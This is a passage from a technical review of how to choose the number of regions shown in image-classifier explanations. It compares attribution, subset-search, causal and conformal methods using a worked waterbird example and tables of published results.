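|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask one region | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.15 | L, then H or W | 0.85 |
| Reveal one region | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | −0.15 | H, W | 0.60 |
| Shapley values | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.15 | H, W | 0.60 |
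| LIME, very wide weighting | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.15 | H, W | 0.60 |
| LIME, default weighting | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.16 | L, then H or W | 0.85 |

The best pair scores 0.85, but three of the five rules don't select it. The wing adds 0.60 when the head is masked and nothing when the head is visible, and a single number per region can't record both values. Shapley values average the two to 0.30, which isn't what the wing adds in either case.

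With very wide weighting, LIME's linear model has a constant term of 0.15, so it predicts 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.75 for {H, W} and 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.70 for {H, L}. The true scores are 0.60 and 0.85. The model is off by 0.15 on all sixteen sets, which is enough to put the two pairs in the wrong order.

Rank-and-cut selects duplicates when regions are redundant, and it can miss regions that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if all four parts of a shape are visible and 0 otherwise. Under very wide weighting, LIME's limiting coefficient for each part is 1/8, so an unrelated region that always adds 0.2 to the score would outrank all four. Each part's Shapley value would be 1/4, so ranking by Shapley values would put all four above the unrelated region.

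The k best regions form the best set of k when their contributions add up. In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study networks that process each input feature in a separate small network and sum the outputs. They rank features by how far each could push the total towards a different prediction. Swapping a feature in a sufficient set for a higher-ranked one keeps the set sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set consists of the top-ranked features. This argument doesn't apply to ordinary image classifiers, because their later layers combine information from different regions.

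### Greedy selection

Subset search scores sets of regions instead of giving each region a single score. It usually selects greedily, starting from a blank image and repeatedly adding the region that raises an objective $F$ the most, until it has k regions. With the class score as the objective on the waterbird photo, the head and the wing tie at 0.60 in the first step, ahead of the other two regions at 0.25 and −0.15, so the search picks one of them. If it picks the head, the second step compares {H, W} at 0.60, {H, L} at 0.85 and {H, B} at 0.45, and adds the lake. The search skips the wing because it adds nothing to the score once the head is included.

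Greedy selection carries a guarantee when $F$ satisfies two conditions. It must be monotonic, meaning that adding a region never lowers it. It must also be submodular, which means that a region adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger one containing it:

$$F(A \cup \{i\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{i\}) - F(B) \quad \text{whenever } A \subseteq B \text{ and } i \notin B.$$

If the score is monotonic and submodular and the empty set scores 0, the greedy set reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best value any set of k regions can reach. The waterbird's class score is submodular, but the branch stops it from being monotonic. Without the branch, both conditions hold, so the greedy pair must score at least 63% of 0.85, or 0.54. The pair {H, W} scores 0.60, so it would also meet this bound. The guarantee rules out very poor selections, but it doesn't ensure that the selected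 set is sufficient.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Less Is More*, built the best-known version of this approach for images. They cut the image into a grid of patches, rank the patches with an existing attribution method, and group patches of similar rank into regions, so the patches of one region need not touch. Their objective is the sum of four scores:

- *Confidence*: how certain a network trained to estimate its own uncertainty is about the selected regions.
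- *Effectiveness*: how different the selected regions are from one another, which discourages near-duplicates.
- *Consistency*: how closely the network's internal features for the selected regions match those of the target, which can be the whole image or the class.
- *Collaboration*: how far the features of the remaining regions depart from that target.

On two face datasets and one bird dataset, their insertion scores (which track the class score as regions appear in order of rank) were 0.2% to 6.1% better than those of HSIC-Attribution, a strong earlier method. For birds that the classifier had misclassified, the gain was 18.4%. In such cases the selected regions can point to the source of the error, such as a dark background.

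Chen and colleagues state that their objective is monotonic and submodular, assuming that every added region contributes to the interpretation. Their claim depends largely on that assumption. Adding a near-duplicate region can lower the effectiveness score, because it reduces the distance between a region and its closest match. Class scores aren't monotonic either, as shown by the earlier example in which the prediction changed from ladybug to newt.

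Collaboration between regions raises a different difficulty. In the waterbird example, removing the wing from the full image doesn't change the class score, but removing it after the head lowers the score by 0.60. The wing therefore adds more to the set of removed regions when the head is already in it, which submodularity forbids. The 63% figure is best read as a property of an idealised objective, and the evidence for the method on real classifiers comes from its test results.

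A later version drops two of the four scores. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, use the sum

$$F(S) = p(S) + 1 - p(V \setminus S),$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class being explained. The first term rewards sufficiency, and the rest rewards necessity. They call the method LIMA for image classifiers and use a counterpart, EAGLE, for multimodal language models. Their aim is to use the selected regions during training, to penalise a model when its top region falls outside an area that people have marked as relevant.

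Under the new objective, greedy selection now chooses the waterbird's head and wing. With the class score in place of the probability, {H, W} gets 0.60 + 1 − 0.10 = 1.50, and {H, L} gets 0.85 + 1 − 0.45 = 1.40. In this example, each region adds exactly twice its Shapley value to the objective, whatever set it joins, so the search simply ranks regions by Shapley value. The selected pair is the necessary one, but it fails the sufficiency threshold. Readers can't tell from a caption that says only "greedy subset selection" whether the search was meant to support a claim of necessity or of sufficiency.

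Greedy selection can also miss regions that matter only in combination. If two matching words raise the score only when both are visible, neither raises it at the first step, and the search may select k other regions. Beam search keeps several partial sets at each step, which reduces this risk and can also produce several sufficient sets.

### Backward elimination

Backward elimination starts from the full image instead. It masks each region in turn, leaving it masked if the remaining regions are still sufficient and restoring it if not. The user sets a threshold for sufficiency, and the method returns however many regions that threshold requires.

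With the waterbird's threshold of 0.63 and the order H, W, L, B, the steps are:

1. Mask the head. The score stays at 0.70, so the head stays masked.
2. Mask the wing. The score falls to 0.10, so the wing returns.
3. Mask the lake. The score falls to 0.45, so the lake returns.
4. Mask the branch. The score rises to 0.85, so the branch stays masked.

The result is {W, L}, but it would have been {H, L} if the order had started with the wing. Regions that work in combination are all visible at the start, so this method is less likely than greedy selection to overlook them.

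One pass can keep a region that it should have dropped. Suppose the threshold is 85% of the full score, or 0.595, and the order is L, H, W, B. Masking the lake first lowers the score to 0.45, because the branch is still visible and pulls the score down. The lake therefore stays, and the pass ends with {W, L}. But the wing alone scores 0.60, which is above the threshold. The lake was needed only to offset the branch, which the pass masked after it had already decided to keep the lake. Repeating the pass until it drops nothing more fixes this case.

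A set from which no region can be dropped may not be the smallest sufficient set. If a classifier can recognise a bird from its beak alone, or from its feet and tail together, backward elimination that tests the beak first will drop it and end with the feet and tail. Bassan and colleagues distinguish *subset-minimal* sets, which contain no smaller sufficient set, from *cardinally minimal* sets, which have the fewest features of any sufficient set.

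Certifying either kind is hard for a general classifier. Showing that a set of ten regions contains no smaller sufficient set can require testing all 1,023 of its proper subsets. If the classifier were monotonic, ten tests would be enough, one for each region removed. Kelly and Chockler prove that the decision problems for several kinds of minimal explanation are co-NP-complete. This means that a single smaller sufficient set refutes a claim of minimality, but no known method can confirm every true claim without exponential work in the worst case, so practical tools return approximations.

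### Optimised masks

A different approach avoids testing sets one by one. It treats visibility as a continuous quantity between 0 and 1 for each pixel and adjusts all the values together, following the classifier's gradients. SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, works this way:

1. Compute the output to preserve, such as the class probability, for the original image.
2. Start with a uniform mask and a budget $\alpha$ of 0.25, which sets the mask's average value before it is clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
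3. Build a composite image. Visible pixels come from the original, and the rest come from a heavily blurred copy and a distorted copy (warped, flipped and recoloured).
4. Apply random crops, rotations and colour changes to the composite, run the classifier, and measure the squared difference from the original output.
5. Adjust the mask and the budget to reduce that difference plus a penalty of $2\alpha$, then repeat from step 3, up to 2,000 times.

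Because the average is fixed, raising one pixel's mask value lowers the others. Most values end up close to 0 or 1 without an explicit threshold. The penalty favours small masks, so it also discourages adding a second copy of evidence already in the mask.

The resulting mask covers an area of any shape instead of k regions. Turning it into a top-k explanation requires averaging the mask within each region and keeping the k regions with the highest averages, which brings back the problems of rank-and-cut.

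Trędowicz and colleagues tested the masks by keeping the top 10% of pixels and filling in the rest by noisy interpolation from their neighbours. The class probability on one vision transformer averaged 74.2%, against 56.4% for the best competing method. Running the optimisation for longer lowered the average in this test, from 79.6% after 50 steps to 73.1% after 500, because the mask becomes sparser and fewer pixels have a meaningful rank. The researchers also warn that a mask is sufficient only together with the composite that produced it. The blurred and distorted copies come from the same photo, so they may still carry some of its evidence.

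### Causal responsibility: ReX

ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, draws its own regions as it searches. It builds on the theory of actual causality, which defines when one particular event caused another. A region's responsibility, the central quantity in ReX, is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the region, or 0 if no such set does. A region that is sufficient by itself has a responsibility of 1, and a region that is sufficient only together with one other has 1/2.

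The procedure has two parts. The first ranks the pixels:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the classifier on every combination of masked and visible rectangles, and note which combinations keep the original class on top.
3. Compute each rectangle's responsibility from these results.
4. Divide the rectangles in a successful combination into four again and repeat. If the combination has two rectangles, keep one intact while dividing the other, since the class may depend on both.
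5. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility, and spread each rectangle's responsibility evenly over its pixels.
6. Repeat from a new random division, 20 times by default, and combine the results.

The second part of ReX adds pixels to a blank image in order of responsibility until the classifier returns the original class. This test against the classifier separates ReX from an ordinary ranking. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* that responsibility tends to concentrate on the pixels that appear most often in successful combinations.

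On the waterbird photo, with 0.63 as the test for success, the head, wing and lake each belong to a minimal sufficient pair. Each has a responsibility of 1/2, and the branch has 0. If the tie is broken with the head and wing first, the second part adds both before the lake and stops with three regions when two would have been enough.

The published algorithm computes responsibility slightly differently. It counts how many other regions must be masked before a region becomes decisive, adds one, and divides 1 by the result. The lake is decisive from the start and gets 1, while the head and wing get 1/2 each, so the second part finds a minimal pair. In general, though, Chockler and colleagues guarantee only that the final set is sufficient, not that it is minimal.

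They compared ReX with eight other methods by applying the second part of the procedure to each method's ranking. For ResNet50 on ImageNet photos, ReX needed an average of 3.3% of the image to restore the class, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, 6.5% for LIME and 67% for KernelSHAP. On a vision transformer, ReX needed 17% and LIME 22%. ReX was designed to minimise this percentage, and the default settings used for every tool may explain part of KernelSHAP's result. Still, the comparison shows that rank-and-cut methods can include many pixels that the prediction doesn't require.

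### One filler, many fillers and every permitted value

Greedy selection, backward elimination and ReX usually test sufficiency with one filler. A stricter definition requires the prediction to stay the same whatever the hidden regions contain. Logicians call a minimal set with this property an abductive explanation. Kelly and Chockler show that their own definition of a sufficient set becomes that of an abductive explanation if the set must work for all possible contents of the hidden regions instead of one filler.

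A modest step in that direction is to restore the hidden regions in every combination and check that the score stays above the threshold. The waterbird's {H, L} passes, because its score stays between 0.70 and 0.85 whatever else is visible. The head alone fails even at the lower threshold of 0.595, because its score drops from 0.60 with everything else masked to 0.45 when the branch is restored.

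Bassan and colleagues go further and require a proof of sufficiency. A set $S$ is provably sufficient if the prediction stays the same for every permitted value of the features outside $S$. A verifier, a program that analyzes the network's equations instead of sampling inputs, either proves this or finds a counterexample. Backward elimination works as before, except that it calls the verifier wherever it previously ran the classifier. A single pass is enough, even for a classifier that isn't monotonic, because adding features to a provably sufficient set can't make it insufficient. If the prediction stays the same for every permitted value of the features outside $S$, it also stays the same when some of those features keep their original values.

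The difference from sampling matters in practice. In a credit-scoring example, the verifier shows that small changes to either of two features can reverse a positive decision. A user who looks only at each feature's score might conclude that a third feature alone determines the decision.

"Every permitted value" usually means every value within a small distance of the original, because proofs over wider ranges are harder. For a photo, such a proof shows that slight changes outside the selected regions can't alter the prediction. It doesn't show that the selected regions would be enough to produce the same prediction if the rest of the photo were removed. Nor does passing that removal test guarantee that the prediction will survive slight changes outside the regions.

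The proofs also take a lot of computation. Each one is an NP-hard problem, and backward elimination needs one per feature. Finding the smallest set for a standard network can take exponentially many proofs, which Bassan and colleagues call infeasible even for toy examples. Their additive networks need only a logarithmic number after some preparation, because the features don't interact.

*MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) tests more than one filler but stops short of a proof. It explains classifiers of point clouds, which are three-dimensional shapes stored as sets of points. The method fills each hidden region with a random patch of realistic geometry, and counts a set of visible regions as sufficient if the prediction stays the same with at least a chosen probability. It draws samples until a statistical test determines whether the set is sufficient or the sampling limit is reached. The resulting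 claim is explicitly limited to that source of replacements and that probability.

To shorten the search, MiSS discards every subset of a set that has failed. This is safe only if sufficiency is monotonic, which Xing and Lagniez state as an assumption. The assumption fails for the waterbird. At the 0.595 threshold, {H, B} fails with 0.45, so the search would discard the head alone, which passes with 0.60. Any region that counts against the class can cause the same error.

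### Cost in model calls

The number of times a method runs the classifier is a fairer basis for comparison than time, which depends on hardware. For a photo with 49 regions and k = 5:

| Method | Model calls | For n = 49, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Masking one region at a time | n + 1 | 50 |
| Backward elimination, one pass | n + 1 | 50 (k follows from the threshold) |
| Greedy selection on the class score | kn − k(k − 1)/2 | 235 |
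| Greedy selection with a removal term | twice as many | 470 |
| LIME | chosen by the user | 1,000 by default for images |
| Testing every set of five | n!/(k!(n − k)!) | 1,906,884 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 560 trillion |

SEAMS and ReX don't start from a given set of regions, so they don't fit the table. SEAMS used 6,000 calls per image in its main comparison, about the same as two older mask-optimisation methods, and 600 in its 50-step version. Each call also takes more computation because SEAMS needs gradients, which many commercial systems don't provide. The number of calls ReX makes grows at most linearly with the number of pixels and the number of random divisions. On the same hardware, Chockler and colleagues found that ReX and LIME each took about 4 seconds per image to produce a ranking, and that ReX took about 6 seconds with its final selection included.

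For a few dozen regions, greedy selection on the class score needs fewer model calls than LIME does with its default settings. With 1,000 smaller regions and k = 50, greedy selection needs 48,775 calls, while LIME still runs as many as the user sets, though its estimates become noisier. A common compromise is to pick a few dozen candidates with a ranking that needs few calls, then run the subset search on those. The search may then miss any region that the ranking undervalues, such as one half of a redundant pair.

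## Choosing k

Rank-and-cut and greedy selection both need a value for k, and most people use their software's default. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant K throughout the LIME paper. They suggested that K could be as large as the user can handle or vary by input, but left other values to future work. Their 10 superpixels for the guitar photograph and the LIME software's usual five are conventions that don't adapt to the prediction being explained.

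Other rules choose k using the regions' area, their attribution scores, the class score, a penalty for each region, or tests on earlier images. Below, $\pi(i)$ is the region ranked $i$-th, with $\pi(1)$ the highest, and $v(S)$ is still the class score when only the regions in $S$ are visible.

### Fixing k or the area in advance

The simplest rule keeps the first k regions of the ranking:

$$S = \{\pi(1), \dots, \pi(k)\}.$$

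Fixing k in advance gives every reader the same number of regions and prevents anyone from adjusting k afterwards to make a picture look better. This rule works best when the number of relevant features is known. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) could use k = 3 for an artificial dataset because the dataset was built with exactly three informative features, but nobody knows that number for a real photo.

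A fixed k can be too small or too large. For the waterbird, k = 2 is too small when regions are ranked by Shapley value, because the top two, the head and wing, aren't sufficient together. For a photo in which one region decides everything, k = 5 adds four regions that hardly matter, and the reader can't tell that they hardly matter.

Fixing the area instead of the count makes explanations comparable across segmentations. The rule adds regions in order of rank for as long as they fit within a share $a$ of the image:

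$$k = \max\Bigl\{j : \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{j} |R_{\pi(i)}| \le a\Bigr\}.$$

However, the area that a prediction depends on varies with the size of the object. A budget of 10% may cover a distant bird several times over but only part of a bird that fills the frame. A budget also excludes any region larger than itself. If the lake covered 40% of the waterbird photo, a budget of 20% would exclude it. No set of regions without the lake scores above 0.60, so no explanation within that budget could be sufficient.

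### A share of the total attribution

A third rule keeps regions until their attribution scores add up to a chosen share $\tau$ of the total. Conti and colleagues use it when they have no prior information about how many features matter. They take absolute values, rescale them to sum to 1, and define

$$k = \min\Bigl\{j : \sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha_{\pi(i)} \ge \tau\Bigr\},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the rescaled score of feature $i$. In one of their experiments, $\tau$ is 0.8.

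For the waterbird, the absolute Shapley values are 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, which already sum to 1.00. The running total is 0.30 after the head, 0.60 after the wing and 0.85 after the lake, so an 80% share needs k = 3. The rule gives longer explanations when the evidence for a prediction is spread over more regions. Once the attribution scores exist, it needs no further runs of the classifier.

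The rule makes that saving by never checking the selected regions against the classifier, which is also its main weakness. Suppose masking one region at a time gives attribution scores of 0 for the head and the wing, 0.25 for the lake and −0.15 for the branch. The absolute values sum to 0.40, and the lake accounts for 62.5% of that, so reaching an 80% share requires adding the branch. Together, the lake and the branch hold 100% of the attribution but have a class score of 0.10.

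The choice of k also depends on how the rule treats negative scores. With Shapley values and a 70% share, the rule selects three regions if it counts absolute values. If it counts only positive values, the total is 0.85. The head and wing supply 0.60 of that, or 71%, so the rule stops at those two regions, which aren't sufficient.

Fine segmentations also cause a problem because estimated attribution scores are rarely exactly zero, even for regions that have no effect, and many small scores add up. If the waterbird photo had 96 more such regions, each with a spurious score of 0.01, the total would rise from 1.00 to 1.96. Reaching 80% of that total would require all four original regions and 57 of the irrelevant ones.

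Random variation in the scores can also change k from one run to the next. Conti and colleagues prove that k is likely to stay the same when the running total exceeds the target by a wide margin compared with the noise. Their proof assumes that the scores vary independently, which can hold only approximately for scores that must sum to 1. In the waterbird example, the head, wing and lake have a combined share of 0.85, which exceeds the target by 0.05. If noise lowers that share to 0.79, the rule adds the branch.

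In one experiment, LIME and SHAP were each run repeatedly on 50 rows from each of four tabular datasets, with the target at 0.8. LIME selected the reference set, derived from its average scores, in every run for only 21 of the 200 rows, while SHAP did so for 166.

### The smallest set that passes a test

To support a claim of sufficiency, the rule for choosing k has to use the classifier's output. Such a rule sets k to the size of the smallest set $S$ with $v(S) \ge t$, where $t$ is the threshold from the first section. In practice, people add regions in a fixed order and stop at the first set that reaches $t$, so k depends on the order. For the waterbird, reaching 0.63 takes k = 3 in the Shapley order (H, W, L), which puts the interchangeable regions H and W next to each other, but only k = 2 in the greedy order (H, L).

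Another version of the rule requires only that the original class remain on top. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) prefer this version in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*. They object to structured attention graphs, an earlier method that accepts a set of patches if its score exceeds a chosen fraction of the full image's score. If the classifier was unsure about the full image, a set can pass this test even though another class scores higher. Suppose the full image scores 0.40 for "otter" and the threshold is 90% of that, or 0.36. A set that scores 0.37 for "otter" and 0.50 for "beaver" would pass.

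Keeping the class on top has the opposite defect, because a class can rank first with a low score. The "wash basin" pixels in the first section kept their class with a score of 0.04, and Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that some of their sets have very low confidence. It is safer to require both that the class stays on top and that its score stays above the threshold.

Finding the first set that passes takes at most one run of the classifier per region. A binary search could cut 49 runs to about six, but it works only if the score never falls below the threshold again after rising above it. The sea turtle example, where the label changed to "coral reef", shows why that isn't a safe assumption.

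### A price for every region

Instead of a threshold, the rule can charge for each region:

$$\max_S \; v(S) - \lambda |S|.$$

With a penalty of $\lambda$ per region, an extra region enters only if it raises the class score by more than $\lambda$. The general objective of Ribeiro and colleagues similarly combines a term for how badly the linear model fits with a term $\Omega$ for its complexity. They then set $\Omega$ to zero for up to K features and to infinity beyond that, which turned the penalty into a hard limit.

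The best score for the waterbird is 0.60 with one region, 0.85 with two or three, and 0.70 with all four. A penalty below 0.25 per region selects two regions, the lake and either the head or the wing. A penalty between 0.25 and 0.60 selects only the head or the wing, and a higher one selects no regions. No positive penalty selects three regions, because the third adds nothing to the score. In this respect the rule does better than stopping at a threshold in ranked order, which kept both the head and the wing.

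But $\lambda$ is hard to set because it has no natural value. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.10 may suit a prediction with a score of 0.95, but if another prediction's score of 0.30 comes from four regions that add 0.075 each, the rule returns no regions at the same setting. The meaning of $\lambda$ also changes if we switch from probabilities to the classifier's raw scores. Nor does the rule guarantee that the regions it returns are sufficient. When $\lambda$ is 0.30, it returns only the head, with a score of 0.60, and doesn't indicate that this is below the 0.63 threshold.

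### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses a model's behaviour on past examples to set a cut-off with a chosen failure rate. Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, apply it to the choice of how much of an image to show. The user states a confidence level, such as 95%, and the method finds one cut-off for the attribution scores that applies to all future images. It has four steps:

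1. Set aside $m$ calibration images and compute attribution scores for each.
2. For each image $i$, find the highest cut-off $\sigma_i$ at which the classifier still predicts the original class from the features that score at least $\sigma_i$, with the rest masked.
3. For a permitted failure rate $\varepsilon$, choose the highest cut-off $\sigma_\varepsilon$ among these that satisfies

$$\frac{|\{i : \sigma_i \ge \sigma_\varepsilon\}| + 1}{m + 1} \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

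4. For a new image, show every feature that scores at least $\sigma_\varepsilon$.

With 999 calibration images and a failure rate of 5%, at least 949 images must have individual cut-offs at or above $\sigma_\varepsilon$. To show whole regions instead of scattered pixels, the method includes a superpixel if enough of its pixels reach the cut-off. The published code divides the image into about 50 SLIC superpixels and includes those with at least 100 such pixels.

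A shared cut-off stays fixed across images, while k varies. With Shapley values, and the 0.63 threshold in place of the class test, the waterbird photo's own cut-off is 0.25, the highest value that still includes the lake. If calibration on other photos gives a shared cut-off of 0.20, the explanation shows the head, wing and lake, and is sufficient. If calibration gives 0.28, the explanation shows only the head and wing, and this photo becomes one of the tolerated failures.

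Alkhatib and Lowry tested the method on six image datasets with ResNet50 classifiers, five attribution methods and between 936 and 3,188 calibration images per dataset. The smallest explanations usually came from FastSHAP, which trains a network to estimate Shapley values quickly. These are its results with superpixels:

| Dataset | Image shown at 85% confidence | At 95% | At 99% | Predictions preserved at the 95% setting |
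|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals 10 | 14% | 24% | 49% | 93.0% |
| Cards | 38% | 66% | 90% | 97.0% |
| Dogs and Cats | 20% | 36% | 74% | 94.9% |
| Imagenette | 23% | 37% | 59% | 96.0% |
| Flowers 102 | 78% | 95% | 99% | 92.7% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 37% | 57% | 88% | 90.5% |

High confidence requires large explanations. On two of the datasets, raising it from 95% to 99% roughly doubles the area. For the flowers, the 95% setting shows nearly the whole photo, so a reader learns almost nothing about where the evidence is. The attribution method matters at least as much as the dataset. With KernelSHAP, the same procedure showed between 94% and 99% of the image on every dataset. The cut-off has to work for almost all images, so if a method ranks features badly on some of them, the explanations for all the others get larger too.

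The area shown can be large partly because attribution scores differ in scale between images. A score of 0.2 may be high in one image and ordinary in another. Standardising the scores within each image before calibration reduced the area shown for Dogs and Cats at 99% confidence from 74% to 45%, while the share of predictions preserved fell only from 98.1% to 97.6%.

The share of predictions preserved often falls below the stated level. It fell short on four of the six datasets at the 95% setting and on all six at the 99% setting, where it ranged from 96.9% to 98.8%. A likely cause is that real classifiers can be non-monotonic, meaning that adding features can change the prediction. The proof bounds how often the shared cut-off is too high for an image and so leaves out a feature needed to preserve the prediction. When the shared cut-off is lower than the image's own, the explanation includes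 extra features, which the proof assumes can't change the prediction.

The guarantee has two other limits. It holds on average over images, so a reader can't use it to tell whether a particular explanation is one of the failures. The method also tests only one filler for the hidden features, the average colour of the training images, although according to the abstract the prediction is preserved whatever those features contain.

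Anyone who can run the classifier can test whether the top k regions are enough to preserve its prediction by masking the rest of the image and running it again. With a few dozen more runs, they could search for a suitable k for that image and skip the calibration. The conformal rule is most useful when a system must produce many explanations quickly, because after calibration it needs only the attribution scores and one stored number.

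### How much of the image classifiers need

Kelly and colleagues measured how the size of the smallest class-preserving set varies between classifiers. They ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 15 classifiers, three from each of five families, and recorded the share of the image that each set covered:

| Family | Average share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
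| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet152 | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

Five patches of a 7 × 7 grid cover about 10% of the image. That is twice the smallest area that any ConvNeXt needs, but less than half of what the Inception networks need. The comparison favors the patches, because ReX selects individual pixels and a set of whole patches would usually have to be larger. Accuracy doesn't determine how much of the image a network needs. The most accurate ViT needs 9.9%, while an EVA network of nearly the same accuracy needs 5.4%.

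The classifiers also rely on different pixels. For pairs of the best networks from each family, the overlap between their pixel sets averaged 0.14 to 0.30, where 1 means identical. A value of k that suits one classifier may therefore be wrong for its replacement, even on the same photos.

When a classifier was wrong, its set was larger by an average of 2.6% of the image. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to identify individual errors. These figures also depend on the filler, a constant value that makes the masked images unlike anything in the training data. Kelly and colleagues suggest that a small set may partly reflect a classifier's tolerance for such images, and that very small sets may indicate overfitting. A small k is therefore not evidence that the classifier is using the right features.

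These measurements concern sufficiency. For necessity, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, masked the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of pixels and recorded the drop in the classifier's confidence. Their images were wafer maps, small pictures of 64 × 64 pixels that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective:

| Classifier and explanation method | Drop after masking the top 5% | Top 10% | Top 20% |
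|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny with Attention Rollout | 0.362 | 0.492 | 0.589 |
| DenseNet121 with Grad-CAM | 0.106 | 0.142 | 0.238 |
| Swin-Tiny with Grad-CAM | 0.034 | 0.086 | 0.210 |
| ResNet18+CBAM with Grad-CAM | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.136 |

Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. In the first row, the top 5% of pixels has a larger effect than the top 20% in any other row, and each further step adds less. In the last row, the second 10% of pixels lowers confidence by 0.090, about twice as much as the first 10%, although a good ranking should put the pixels with the largest effect first.

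The explanation method in the table changes along with the classifier, so the table doesn't show that ViT-Tiny concentrates its evidence in fewer pixels. To separate the effect of the method from that of the classifier, Jia and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the same ViT-Tiny. They masked all the pixels step by step and averaged the class probability over the steps, so a lower score means a better ranking. For ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout scored 0.221, Grad-CAM 0.492 and a random order 0.480. For the ResNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.486 and a random order 0.498. No choice of k will turn a ranking that does no better than chance into a good explanation, so it makes sense to compare the ranking with a random order before choosing k.

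All of these tests filled the masked pixels with zeros. When Jia and colleagues used a blur instead, the order of the classifiers reversed. The same "top 10%" can look decisive or unimportant depending on the filler.

### How much readers can use

A larger explanation takes more effort to read, and whether the extra detail is useful depends on the reader's task. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a system that recommends whether to grant loans. A rejected applicant deciding what to change may want only the most influential factors, but an employee checking whether the system used gender or race needs to see every factor, however small its influence.

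Nofshin and colleagues first tested explanations on simulated users, programs with explicit assumptions about how people learn and remember. They then tested the predictions in studies with people. The three tasks were checking whether a model had relied on a forbidden feature, predicting the model's output (forward simulation), and predicting how the output would change if the input changed (counterfactual simulation). Faithfulness mattered for the first two tasks, and robustness mattered for the third.

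The value of a sparse explanation, one with few features, depended on how much mental effort the user could spend. Users who could spend less effort engaged less with complex explanations, and the studies with people confirmed this trend. The simulated users best predicted the decisions of the top-performing participants, so a simulation may overestimate how large an explanation a typical reader can use.

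The explanations in this work were lists of features with numerical weights. Five patches of a photo may be easier or harder to take in than five weighted features, so the results don't support recommending a particular number of regions. An earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which examined how compactness affects forward simulation, is less relevant to choosing k. It compared models that used two features with models that used eight, whereas choosing k leaves the classifier the same and changes only how much of its behaviour the reader sees.

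The difference between the applicant and the employee does apply to regions. Suppose someone wants to know whether the waterbird classifier uses the background. With the Shapley ranking, k = 2 shows only the head and wing, which suggests that it doesn't, while k = 3 also shows the lake. In a real case, SLIC left some of the identification codes on the scanned documents so far down the ranking that no readable top-k picture would have included them. Someone looking for a forbidden feature should check its rank and attribution score directly, whatever k is.

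### A procedure for setting and reporting k

Since no single rule suits every purpose, the choice should start from the claim that the picture is meant to support. The following steps take about 100 runs of the classifier for a photo with 49 regions, plus whatever the ranking or search required:

1. Choose the claim, the filler and the threshold before looking at any results.
2. Reveal the regions one at a time in the selected order and record the class score at each k. For a claim of necessity, start from the full image and mask them in the same order.
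3. Plot the score against k, with a random order for comparison if the budget allows it.
4. For sufficiency, take the smallest k from which the score stays above the threshold and the class stays on top. For necessity, take the smallest k from which the score stays below the threshold. For a plain ranking, use a k fixed in advance.
5. Report k together with the score it reaches.

For the waterbird, the plot would show these values, with the regions in the order of their Shapley values (H, W, L, B) or in the order that greedy selection on the class score adds them (H, L, W, B):

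| k | Only the first k visible, Shapley order | Only the first k visible, greedy order | First k masked, Shapley order | First k masked, greedy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Sufficiency at 0.63 takes three regions in the Shapley order and two in the greedy order. Necessity at 0.35 takes two in the Shapley order and three in the greedy order. Neither order gives the shorter explanation for both claims, so the claim being made should determine the selection method as well as k.

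Plotting the whole curve before choosing k avoids stopping too early, which can happen with the popular shortcut of stopping where the curve flattens. In the second column, the curve is flat between k = 1 and k = 2 because the wing duplicates the head, and it rises again when the lake appears. Someone who stopped at the first flat stretch would show only the head and miss the background.

Sometimes the required k is larger than a reader can use. If the explanation is cut to five regions without comment, it shows only a ranking, not a sufficient set of regions. A coarser segmentation may reduce k, but it makes the regions less precise. Otherwise, the caption can say that the list is incomplete, for example "the first 5 of the 12 regions needed to keep 90% of the score". Readers should also be told when a prediction has no short explanation of this kind, such as when it needs 30 of 49 regions.

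For the waterbird, the sufficiency and necessity pictures both have k = 2 but mark different regions. The caption for the sufficiency claim might read, "2 of 4 regions, selected greedily on the class score. Score with the others masked: 0.85. Full image: 0.70. Threshold: 0.63." The caption for the necessity claim might read, "2 of 4 regions, ranked by Shapley value. Score with these two masked: 0.10. Full image: 0.70. Threshold: below 0.35."

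## Classifiers that select their own regions

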